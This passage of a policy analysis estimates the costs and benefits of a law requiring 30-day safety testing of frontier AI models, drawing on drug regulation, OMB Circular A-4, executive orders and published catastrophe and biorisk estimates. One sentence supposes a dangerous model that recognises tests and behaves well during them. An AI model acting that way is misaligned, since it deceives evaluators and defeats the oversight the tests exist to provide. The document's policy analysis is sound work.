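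William Wardell, a pharmacologist, answered that challenge by comparing the United States with Britain. He found that Britain had gained more from getting new drugs early than it had lost through side effects. One of those early drugs, practolol, suited some heart patients with asthma who couldn't tolerate the American alternative, but its maker later withdrew it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's denials that American patients were getting drugs late.

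The hearings did not resolve the largest disagreement. An FDA witness said that nobody knew what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. The agency still concluded that the law's benefits outweighed its costs, though it had measured neither. Peltzman's 1973 paper left out drug safety, and Seidman describes Peltzman's separate attempt to include it as highly speculative. Since safety is the main purpose of an AI testing mandate, Peltzman's estimate of a 5% to 10% tax is evidence only about costs.

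The drug figures probably overstate what a 30-day AI test would cost relative to the size of the market. Most of the loss came from drugs that companies never developed because trials had become so long and expensive, and a month's delay is much less likely to make a developer abandon a model. But requirements can grow. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages for another in 1962 and about 72,000 for a third in 1968.

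Regulators also have reasons to delay that are unrelated to the evidence. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said the agency couldn't find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. An official who approved a dangerous AI model would face similar hearings, but people who would have benefited from a delayed model may never know what they missed.

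### A quick test or an accurate one

The EPA study of chemical testing compared a six-month assessment with an eight-year one. Before counting delay, the slow assessment was worth $10 billion more in the scenario described earlier. *Case Study Results* (Hagiwara, 2023) puts the cost of waiting at $12 billion for the quick assessment and $169 billion for the slow one, or roughly $2 billion a month. At that rate, the extra accuracy was worth about five more months of waiting, but the slow assessment took seven and a half more years. The quick tests themselves cost about $200,000 and the slow ones about $4 million, too little to affect the comparison.

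Paoli (2023), in *Value of Information Case Study*, summarises 153 scenarios for a regulator who weighs health benefits against the cost of controls. The quick assessment was better than the slow one in all 153, by a median of $47 billion over 20 years. After subtracting delay and testing costs, the slow assessment did more harm than good in 48% of scenarios, and the quick one did in 19%. For a regulator who acts only when a risk exceeds a fixed target, the quick assessment was better in 83% of scenarios.

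In Hagiwara's main scenarios, both assessments had a negative value when people's exposure to the chemical was highest, because the expected harm was so great that regulators should have acted without waiting even six months. The value of the slow assessment became positive in the scenario described earlier when the illness was mild, costing $1,000 per person per year instead of the usual $10,000.

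Delay can prolong harm from a chemical because people remain exposed while the agency studies it. A model that testers hold back before release can't harm the public in the meantime, but waiting delays its benefits. The chemical example is closer to a model that is already in use, inside a company or by the public, while testers examine it. A slow test of such a model can be dangerous as well as expensive.

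The same comparison works for AI. In the worked example, each percentage point of sensitivity (the share of dangerous models that the test catches) is worth $96 million, equal to the cost of just under two days of delay at $50 million a day. Another 30 days of testing is therefore worthwhile only if it raises sensitivity by about 16 percentage points without causing more false alarms. At $5 million a day, less than two percentage points would be enough.

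An agency could also run a quick test on every model and the longer one only on those that the quick test flags. With 11% of models flagged, as in the worked example, an extra 30 days for those models adds an average of 3.3 days per model, at a cost of $165 million. The longer test could clear many false positives, but the agency would not run it on dangerous models that the quick test missed.

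## What Circular A-4 says about paying for information

Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has a short passage on when an agency should pay to learn more before it makes a rule. OMB wrote the passage for agencies deciding what to study themselves, so it only partly fits a rule that requires companies to test their models.

### Which version applies

The version of Circular A-4 in force is the one OMB issued in September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but *Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025), signed on 31 January 2025, directed the budget director to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the earlier one. OMB's list of memoranda shows that the director did so on 12 February. The list runs to late June 2026 and includes no later memorandum on the circular.

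Some guides still describe the 2023 version as current, and an undated copy of OMB's *Circulars* page also lists it. The two versions differ on points that matter for a testing mandate, so a cost estimate based on the wrong one could be very inaccurate. OMB announced in April 2025 that it had also restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94, a companion circular on federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). That text would matter if Congress paid government staff to do the testing.

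The 2003 version may not last either. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

### Learning before regulating

Under the 2003 text, an agency should consider more research before making a rule if uncertainty has a significant effect on its conclusion about net benefits. If it goes ahead without that research, it should explain why the costs of getting more information, "including any harm from delay in public protection", exceed the information's value, according to the instruction quoted in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025). Dudley once ran the OMB office that reviews agencies' rules.

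If an agency lacks data, it may treat delaying the decision as one of its formal alternatives. It then has to weigh the benefits of waiting against the costs of study and delay. OMB pointed agencies to formal tools for valuing information, which it called "well developed", but didn't require agencies to use them.

The 2003 text also recommends real options analysis, a method businesses use to value investments. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, explains that the method treats an initiative as something the business may do but doesn't have to. Instead of acting now, the business can decide later, with more information. The OECD uses a related term, quasi-option value, for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

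Suppose a rule would make developers build $400 million of secure testing facilities that have no other use. There is a 50% chance that the tests will work and prevent $1 billion of harm, and a 50% chance that they will be useless. If the agency acts now, the expected net benefit is $100 million. It could instead spend a year and $20 million on a pilot, and require the facilities only if the tests work. If $100 million of the preventable harm would happen during that year, waiting has an expected net benefit of:

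0.5 × ($900 million − $400 million) − $20 million = $230 million

Under the 2003 text, the agency should count the $130 million it gives up by not waiting as a cost of acting immediately. If more than $360 million of preventable harm would happen during the year, the agency should act now.

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) covered the same ground in softer language.

| Subject | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version (revoked) |
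|---|---|---|
| More research before a rule | The agency should consider it, and should explain a decision to go ahead without it | The agency may wish to consider original research |
| Missing data | Consider putting off the decision | Consider collecting data as part of the rule |
| Real options | Count the value of waiting as a cost of acting now, if waiting reduces uncertainty and some costs are irreversible | May be useful, particularly where irreversibility matters |
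| Probability distributions of costs and benefits | Required for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more | Expected at the same threshold "when feasible and appropriate" |
| Break-even analysis | The agency should do it if unquantified effects are likely to be important | The agency may consider it |
| Default discount rates | 3% and 7% | 2% |

The 2003 version requires more of the agency, but the 2023 version fits a testing mandate better in one respect, because it recognised that a rule can itself be a way to collect data. The 2003 passage treats learning as something an agency does before it regulates, so an opponent of a mandate could cite it as a reason to wait. A supporter could answer that the mandate is how the government would learn, and that it would learn little by waiting. Who is right depends on how much the government can learn from voluntary testing, so the agency should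 include continued voluntary testing among its alternatives.

A testing mandate could easily reach the $1 billion threshold. In the middle case above, a 30-day delay costs $1.5 billion per model, so delaying one model a year would be enough. The agency would then have to estimate how likely different levels of cost and benefit are, instead of giving only a best guess. It would have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the chance that a model is dangerous. Both versions allow this and mention the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing the group's answers.

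### The rules that set the price

Agencies following the 2003 version present their results at two discount rates, 7%, which approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, and 3%, which approximates the return savers get on long-term government debt. A benefit of $1 billion ten years from now is worth $744 million today at 3% and $508 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters little for a test whose costs and benefits both come within a year or two, but more if the harm would come much later, for instance because thieves kept a stolen model until they found a use for it. Dudley criticised OMB's 2023 proposal to use a single rate (1.7% in the draft), arguing that OMB didn't know the right rate well enough to drop the range.

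Agencies put a price on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. In 2003, OMB reported that most estimates fell between $1 million and $10 million and let agencies choose the value. The Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, 50 deaths come to $660 million, about two-thirds of the $1 billion of property damage that the FRONTIER Act also counts as catastrophic. The method suits small risks spread over many people. It is much less reliable for an event that could kill a large part of the population, because there is no ordinary market in which people pay for protection from such an event.

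The agency should normally use expected values and assume that society is risk neutral, meaning that a 1% chance of losing $500 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $5 billion. The 2023 draft moved away from this approach. Dudley defends it, arguing that regulations affect large populations, so the average over many cases is what matters. That argument is good for car accidents but weaker for an AI catastrophe, which might happen once and hit everyone together, leaving no other cases to average over. The 2003 text allows an agency to depart from risk neutrality if it explains why, and for a testing mandate the agency should at least show how much doing so changes the result.

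The main estimate covers people in the United States, and the agency reports effects abroad separately. That estimate would therefore exclude harm that an American model does to foreign hospitals, which would make a mandate look less valuable. It would also exclude the benefits that foreign users lose while they wait for a release, which would make the mandate look less costly.

The baseline can change the result even more. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, tells agencies implementing a new law to compare their rule mainly with the world before the law. Otherwise, if Congress passed a testing mandate, the Commerce Department could claim that its own rule cost almost nothing because the law already required the tests. Clark lets agencies add a second comparison, with the law already in place, to show the effect of their own choices, such as the length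 of the testing period.

Companies may also begin testing because they expect a law. If the agency puts that testing in the baseline, it will understate both the costs and the benefits of the law. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, recommends separating the effects of early compliance from those of the agency's own decision. For AI, it would be hard to tell whether a developer had hired an auditor because of a pending bill, the White House accord or its own worries.

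### Break-even analysis

When an agency can't put a value on an important benefit, OMB's 2003 text tells it to work out how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. If a rule costs C a year and would help prevent a catastrophe costing L, it breaks even when it reduces the yearly probability of that catastrophe by:

Break-even reduction = C / L

To break even, a mandate that cost $600 million a year would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, or that of a $50 billion catastrophe by 1.2 points.

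The calculation is useful because it lets people argue about whether testing could plausibly reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, instead of how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can answer. It doesn't show whether testing could achieve that reduction. If the yearly chance was only 0.1% to begin with, even a perfect rule couldn't reduce it by that much.

An agency can also get a misleadingly low break-even figure by leaving out some of the costs. In the worked example, false alarms cost $1.96 billion per model, far more than the testing itself, so a figure based only on laboratory bills and paperwork would make the mandate look much easier to justify than it is. Leaving out deterrence makes the mandate look harder to justify, because the benefits of deterrence can exceed the mandate's costs even if no test result ever changes a decision.

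Testing mandates have several unknowns, including the prior, the test's sensitivity and the chance that someone acts on a flag. The agency should show which combinations of these break even, rather than solve for one and fix the others at convenient values. Readers who disagree about the prior can then see how sensitive the test would have to be for the mandate to break even.

### From an agency's own research to a duty on others

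An opponent could reasonably argue that OMB's passage on research doesn't apply to a testing mandate. The passage concerns an agency that is unsure whether to make a rule and can pay to find out more. Under a testing mandate, the agency has already made the rule and is unsure whether to allow a particular model's release. It faces that decision at every launch, and developers and their customers bear most of the cost of testing.

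Most of Circular A-4's reasoning about the value of information applies to mandatory model testing. A test result is worth the same whoever pays for it, and the circular counts costs to companies as well as costs to the government. Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as the investments OMB had in mind, so delaying a release until the results arrive can have the same kind of option value as delaying a rule. The option value is smaller for hosted models because the developer can withdraw them.

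In the 2003 circular, OMB also lists standardised testing and rating systems, voluntary or mandatory, among the alternatives to ordinary regulation, and tells agencies to weigh their costs and benefits. Those costs include the effects of information that people ignore or misread, and companies' incentive to put too much effort into what they must disclose. OMB had consumer products in mind, but these problems closely resemble false reassurance and training to the test in AI.

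Opponents of mandatory testing can cite OMB's suggestion, in the same part of the text, that a voluntary system may be enough because companies that score well will advertise their results. This is the unravelling argument from the economics of disclosure, and it is weak for dangers that buyers don't bear. An agency defending a mandate should therefore base its case mainly on harm to third parties rather than on customers' lack of information.

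A requirement for approval before release is harder to justify. Dudley's comparison of the two versions shows that OMB's 2003 text sets a demanding burden of proof for controls on who may enter a line of production, unless they are indispensable to protect health and safety, as with the tests for commercial pilots. The 2023 draft changed "indispensable" to "needed", which is a lower standard. An AI licence could qualify under either wording, but under the 2003 text, which is in force, the agency would have to show that disclosure, liability or voluntary testing could not provide the necessary protection.

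The case against extending the passage is strongest where a mandate differs from a research project:

- An agency that pays for research has to stop when its budget runs out. Tests that companies pay for never appear in that budget, so the agency has less reason to ask whether one more test is worth it.
- Chemicals don't change when an agency decides to study them, but developers may train towards a test, do less of their other safety work or keep models inside the company.
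- Research for a rule happens once, whereas a mandate buys a new test for every model. Some of those models will be so clearly safe, or so clearly dangerous, that no result could change the decision.
- An agency can act on its own research, but under some of the bills in Congress nobody would have clear authority to act on a bad test.

Repetition can also help, because each round of testing can add to the record of what the tests miss.

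These objections are good reasons to change the calculation, but not to abandon it. A suitable version adds up four quantities for each model the rule would cover:

Yearly net benefit = sum over models of (value of information + harm prevented by changes in developers' behaviour − testing costs − delay costs)

The second term can be negative. The agency should use the prior it expects under the rule rather than today's prior. Suppose a mandate covers ten models a year, each test costs $100 million including delay, and the results are worth $1 billion for each of four models and nothing for the other six. Leaving developers' reactions aside, the mandate has a net benefit of $3 billion a year. Exempting the other six models would raise this to $3.6 billion, if the agency could identify them cheaply in advance.

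### How agencies have costed information rules

Agencies usually estimate the cost of producing information in dollars and describe its value in words. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA can make companies test a chemical if existing data are insufficient, testing is necessary, and the chemical either may pose an unreasonable risk or is produced in large quantities. When the EPA required tests on 17 widely used chemicals under this power in 2006, it compared laboratory and administrative costs with the chemicals' sales but didn't estimate how much harm the results would prevent. The agency later did such a calculation when it compared quick and slow toxicity tests, but it did so to choose between test methods rather than to justify requiring companies to test.

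Large reporting rules have followed the same pattern. In 2009, the EPA estimated that mandatory reporting of greenhouse gas emissions would cost companies $115 million in the first year and $72 million a year after that, and described the benefits qualitatively. It did the same in 2023 for a rule on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It estimated that rule's cost at $843 million, up from about $11 million when it proposed the rule two years earlier, mostly because the earlier estimate had left out many companies that import finished goods. Estimates of the cost of information can therefore be unreliable, even though its cost may be easier to estimate than its value.

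The closest precedent is the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal to require reports on advanced AI models. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations would have reported to the department every quarter, including on the results of their safety tests. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year. The department described the benefit in terms of national defence and gave no dollar figure for it. It hadn't finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

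That $1 million is a poor estimate of what a testing mandate would cost, because the proposal would have required companies only to report on tests, not to run them. Companies could also have released models without waiting for the government. This kind of disclosure requirement can also discourage companies from testing, an effect the estimate of hours left out.

Two older rules went further. In 2008, Customs and Border Protection required importers to send it data on cargo before the ships carrying it left for the United States. The agency estimated that the rule would cost between $890 million and $7 billion a year. The range was wide partly because nobody knew how much the rule would delay shipments. The agency couldn't estimate how much the data would reduce the risk of terrorism, so it calculated how large the reduction would have to be for the rule to break even. The rule resembles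 an AI testing mandate in most important ways, since it used information to screen for a rare catastrophe and delay was a large part of the possible cost.

The Food and Drug Administration put a value on the information itself when it required food labels to list trans fat in 2003. It predicted how shoppers would change what they bought and how manufacturers would change their recipes, and from this estimated that the labels would prevent 250 to 500 deaths a year, with benefits of $900 million to $1.8 billion. The agency could do this because it knew roughly how trans fat affects heart disease and who would act on the label. For an AI test, the government itself would have to determine who would act on the result, by deciding in advance what happens to a model that fails.

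Robinson, who has worked on regulatory analyses for more than 40 years, points out that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits, and some give no figures for benefits at all. Robinson isn't sure whether the cause is a lack of data, time, skill or enforcement, or a fear of undermining policies the administration prefers. A Commerce Department analysis of an AI testing mandate could run into all of these problems, so it would be optimistic to assume that the circular's wording will produce a good estimate.

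### Rules designed for learning

In comments on the 2023 draft, Dudley asked for more value-of-information analysis, focused on the uncertain quantities that affect the result most. An agency could reduce the uncertainty through its own research, or by writing rules that give it flexibility or create natural experiments. The draft mentioned pilot projects, data collection and later reviews only briefly, as options an agency might consider. Dudley called this a missed opportunity and has since noted that the final version was largely unchanged.

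A testing mandate would be a good place to try the idea, because the agency running it could measure the quantities that determine its value. The agency could randomly assign models to a 15-day or a 30-day test and compare what the testers found. With only a handful of frontier models a year, that experiment would take a long time to give a clear answer. The agency would learn faster by recording a provisional verdict midway through each 30-day test and counting how often the second half changed it. If the verdict almost never changed, the agency could shorten the test.

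Dudley also values letting states try different approaches when the problem doesn't cross state lines. This is harder to apply to AI because a developer normally releases the same model everywhere, so there would be no group of users with an untested model for comparison. California, New York and Illinois could still learn from one another's disclosure rules.

### Ten old rules for one new one

Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency that issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and to offset the new costs by removing existing costs. Starting in fiscal year 2026, the budget director gives each agency a yearly limit on the total costs it may add, which can be negative. Clark's guidance applies these requirements to significant rules and measures costs in 2024 dollars with a 7% discount rate.

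Benefits don't count towards the limit. Clark stresses that agencies must still weigh benefits against costs under Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4, so a testing mandate would face two checks. A rule that cost $1 billion and prevented $5 billion of harm would pass the benefit-cost test but still need $1 billion of savings from other rules to stay within the limit.

Counting the restriction of models as a cost, rather than subtracting it from the benefits of testing, does not change net benefits, but it matters under the ten-for-one order. An agency would probably have to count it as a cost under that order. In the worked example, a test with a net value of $3.8 billion leads to an expected $2.2 billion in restriction costs per model, and the agency might have to offset all of it, plus the costs of testing and delay.

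Having the government run the tests wouldn't avoid the problem. A fee that developers pay for a government test is a transfer, so the fee itself doesn't need an offset, but the staff and equipment the government uses may count as costs. Test orders to individual companies may also count if they work like significant rules.

The order has a narrow exemption for national security regulations, which could cover tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons if they meet the conditions in Clark's guidance. The agency's analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's main direct benefit. For a binding rule, the agency and OMB must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice and comment. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department take public comments, so a rule made through that process would probably not qualify. The budget director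 can still exempt a rule for other reasons.

A deadline in the law would help more, because the order wouldn't stop the department from writing a rule that Congress required by a certain date. The department would still have to find the offsets as soon as practicable afterwards, using savings from any of its bureaus or, with OMB's permission, from another agency.

A testing rule could count as deregulation if the government had already restricted a group of models, for instance through export controls, and the rule released those that passed a test. Clark lets agencies claim savings when a rule allows people to make or buy something they couldn't before. The testing rule could then be one of the ten repeals needed for another rule, instead of needing ten repeals of its own. A rule under a new licensing law wouldn't qualify in the same way, because the agency would have to compare it with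 the world before the law, when developers could release their models without a test.

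## A worked price for a 30-day testing requirement

Suppose Congress requires the Commerce Department to hold every new frontier model for 30 days of testing, and an analyst there must estimate what the rule is worth per model. Most of the inputs come from the worked example, and few are based on data.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the model is dangerous | 2% | Illustrative |
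| Loss from a catastrophe (L) | $500 billion | Illustrative; published estimates run from $3 billion to $543.5 trillion |
| Cost of restricting a model (M) | $20 billion | Illustrative |
| Sensitivity without and with the rule | 40% and 60% | Illustrative |
| False-positive rate, with or without the rule | 10% | Illustrative |
| Chance that someone acts on an extra warning | 80% | Illustrative |
| Cost of delay | $50 million a day | Partly sourced: a consumer survey, scaled up by assumption |
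| Cost of testing | $50 million | Illustrative, and above what published prices suggest |

On its own, the test is worth $3.8 billion. Existing tests already provide $1.88 billion of that, so the analyst can credit the rule with only the remaining $1.92 billion. If someone acts on 80% of the extra warnings, the benefit falls to $1.54 billion. Thirty days of delay cost $1.5 billion and the testing itself costs $0.05 billion:

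Net benefit per model = $1.54 billion − $1.50 billion − $0.05 billion = −$0.01 billion

The rule's costs and benefits both exceed $1.5 billion per model, so a net loss of about $14 million is too small to decide whether to adopt it, as a net gain of that size would be.

The 80% may be too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. If CAISI finished 60% of its tests on time and someone acted on 80% of those results, the rule would lose $0.63 billion per model.

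### Which inputs decide the sign

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Less favourable value | Net benefit | More favourable value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.5% | −$0.40 billion | 3% | +$0.75 billion |
| Loss from a catastrophe | $400 billion | −$0.33 billion | $1 trillion | +$1.59 billion |
| Sensitivity the rule adds | 10 points | −$0.78 billion | 30 points | +$0.75 billion |
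| Extra warnings that lead to action | 50% | −$0.59 billion | 100% | +$0.37 billion |
| Cost of 30 days' delay | $6 billion | −$4.51 billion | $0.16 billion | +$1.33 billion |
| Cost of testing | $100 million | −$0.06 billion | $20 million | +$0.02 billion |

The cost of delay affects the result most over these ranges, while the cost of testing hardly affects it. Developers' own data could narrow the range for the cost of delay, but nobody has comparable data on the prior probability or the loss.

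### Why the most thorough test may not be the best

Suppose a 7-day test would add ten percentage points of sensitivity, half as much as the 30-day test. Its benefit is $0.77 billion, its delay costs $0.35 billion and the testing costs $0.05 billion, so its net benefit is $0.37 billion. The other 23 days would add $0.77 billion of benefit but cost $1.15 billion.

If 80% of warnings lead to action, each extra point of sensitivity is worth about $77 million. Delay costs $50 million a day, so testers should continue only while another day adds at least 0.65 points. If the daily gain shrinks steadily, with a total gain of ten points after 7 days and 20 after 30, they should stop after about 12 days, for a net benefit of $0.44 billion. If delay cost $5 million a day instead, they should continue for about 38 days, so a law that sets a fixed number of days implicitly assumes a cost of delay.

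### Four ways to schedule the tests

| Design | Benefit | Delay cost | Testing cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day hold for every model | $1.54 billion | $1.50 billion | $0.05 billion | −$0.01 billion |
| 7-day hold for every model | $0.77 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.05 billion | +$0.37 billion |
| 30-day hold only after a warning sign | $1.08 billion | $0.30 billion | $0.01 billion | +$0.77 billion |
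| Staged release during 30 days of testing | $1.38 billion | $0.90 billion | $0.05 billion | +$0.43 billion |

All four rows use the inputs above, and the two holds for every model need no others except the 7-day test's ten points.

For the hold after a warning sign, the table assumes that 20% of models show some sign of danger in the developer's own tests, and that these include 70% of the dangerous models that the 30-day test would newly catch. The 70% is a guess, but holding only models with warning signs still beats the 7-day hold as long as the signs pick out at least 44% of those dangerous models. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might show no sign, so the regulator should also hold a few models at random to find out what the signs miss.

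For staged release, the table assumes that vetted users get the model during testing and receive 40% of its normal benefits. It also assumes that 10% of the harm from a dangerous model would happen during that time. If more than about 37% of the harm happened then, the net benefit would disappear.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) arrive at a similar design from theory in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, taxes on harm don't work well because developers are more optimistic than society about the risks and the government can't observe what they believe. The best policy has two stages. The regulator first either approves an AI model or orders a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to choose between full release and withdrawal. Harm in their model grows with the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws the product. That is reasonable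 for fraud, but one malicious user in the trial might be enough for a biological attack.

A fixed waiting period may also make things worse. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models a race to release first between two developers whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. If the law makes each developer wait after submitting a finished system, both submit earlier by the length of the wait, so the launch date stays the same but the public gets a less developed and more dangerous system. A minimum standard avoids this because developers gain nothing by submitting a system too early to pass.

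Qi calls the paper preliminary, and the wait it models produces no information, so its result is an argument against waiting without testing. But haste could matter here too, because the 7-day hold would have no net benefit if developers' rush to submit raised the prior from 2% to 2.14%.

### How much a catastrophe could cost

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. Its estimates are rough analogies. For an engineered pandemic, it averaged two estimates of what COVID-19 cost. For blackouts, it assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union went unmet for three months. Its estimate for paralysed infrastructure across the United States ranges from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on whether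 it is scaled up from Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria.

Past disasters suggest that deaths and property damage would make up only part of the cost of an AI catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Lives and property accounted for $56 billion of that, and lost output for most of the rest. The paper predicts the same pattern for an AI catastrophe, partly because insurers would withdraw cover and companies would stop using AI.

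For any loss L, the analyst can calculate the prior at which the 30-day rule breaks even:

Break-even prior = (delay cost + testing cost) / [0.8 × 0.2 × (L − M)]

At $500 billion, this is $1.55 billion divided by $76.8 billion, or 2.02%. There is also an upper limit, above which the government should restrict every model, even one that passes the test.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Priors at which the 30-day rule pays |
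|---|---|---|
| Theft by an AI that hacks financial systems | $3 billion | None |
| An event as costly as the 2001 attacks | $150 billion | 7.5% to 23% |
| Worked example | $500 billion | 2.0% to 7.6% |
| Three months of blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 0.43% to 1.8% |
| Engineered pandemic | $14.4 trillion | 0.067% to 0.28% |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 0.0018% to 0.0074% |

The rule is never worth its cost for the $3 billion theft, because restricting the model would cost more than the theft. In the other rows, the rule is worth its cost when the expected loss from an unrestricted release, p × L, is roughly between $10 billion and $40 billion. An analyst who can't settle how likely or how costly a catastrophe would be may still be able to say whether p × L falls in that range. The upper limits are slightly too low, because delay costs less when the government would have restricted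 the model anyway.

These are mostly worldwide losses, but the main estimate under Circular A-4 covers only people in the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the country bore a proportionate share of the pandemic's cost, its loss would be about $3.8 trillion and the break-even prior would be about 0.26%.

### How likely a catastrophe is

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies should base their misuse limits on expected harm and separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, and describes its results as initial estimates for others to criticise.

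The most useful estimate for pricing a test concerns biological attacks by individuals or very small groups. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. He puts the chance of a resulting epidemic at 0.15% a year without AI help. The chance rises to about 1% a year if AI passes two tests, by enabling another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and by helping them produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

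The increase comes to 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, that is about $100 billion a year, with a plausible range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. This is an average over all years, most of which would have no attack. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were similar or somewhat lower.

If ten frontier models a year shared the $100 billion equally, each would account for $10 billion, almost exactly the break-even point. At the low end of the range, the 30-day rule would have a net cost of at least about $1.4 billion per model, and at the high end the government should restrict every model without waiting for tests. Righetti's estimate also assumes that the models have the dangerous abilities and that nobody has added safeguards. If there were only a 50% chance that a model had those abilities, its expected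 loss would fall to $5 billion and the rule would have a net cost of $0.75 billion.

Dividing the risk equally is doubtful because an attacker would probably use the most helpful model available. Restricting one model therefore prevents little harm if others are just as capable.

Surveys give a similar spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Dividing the extra 1.2 percentage points among ten models gives 0.12 points each. Assuming a $14.4 trillion loss, the 30-day rule would have a net benefit of about $1.2 billion per model.

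Most of these experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The median estimate in a later survey was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two surveys had different panels, but the results suggest that experts raise their estimates less after a capability appears than they predict they will.

The later survey also shows how much a real test can change an earlier estimate. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models. Forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that after the forecasters saw the results,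 their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That drop multiplies the odds by about 0.67, the same as a pass on the existing tests in the worked example. Bad news would have moved the forecasters less than the example assumes. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others had succeeded, the forecasters' median would have been 0.7%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, compared with 6 for a flag in the example. The shift is smaller partly because the forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, on which the trial provides little evidence. If a flag multiplied the odds by only 2.3, a 2% prior would rise to just 4.5%, barely enough to justify restriction. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its reassuring result is out of date.

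If the true chance of an outbreak is 0.2% a year and AI causes all of that risk, each of ten models accounts for 0.02%. No result from the example's test would then justify restricting a model, even to prevent a $14.4 trillion pandemic, and the 30-day rule would waste its full $1.55 billion cost. The published probabilities therefore don't establish whether the rule is worth its cost.

The example also assumes that restricting a model prevents the whole catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a case in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against attempts to get past safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Those measures remove about 89% of the risk that AI added. If restricting a model worked equally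 well, the 30-day rule would lose $0.18 billion instead of $0.01 billion. Part of the 89% reduction also depends on DNA suppliers, whom an AI regulator doesn't control.

### When the loss is human extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what share of GDP a country should spend each year to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If s is that share, a cautious version of the calculation is:

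s / (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size. The 1% is the risk over two decades. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, $10 million, divided by a year's consumption.

In Jones's full model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove half of it. Across 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones considers these risks conservative, since the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers were 5% or 10%. With risks of up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP.

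These results do not count future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

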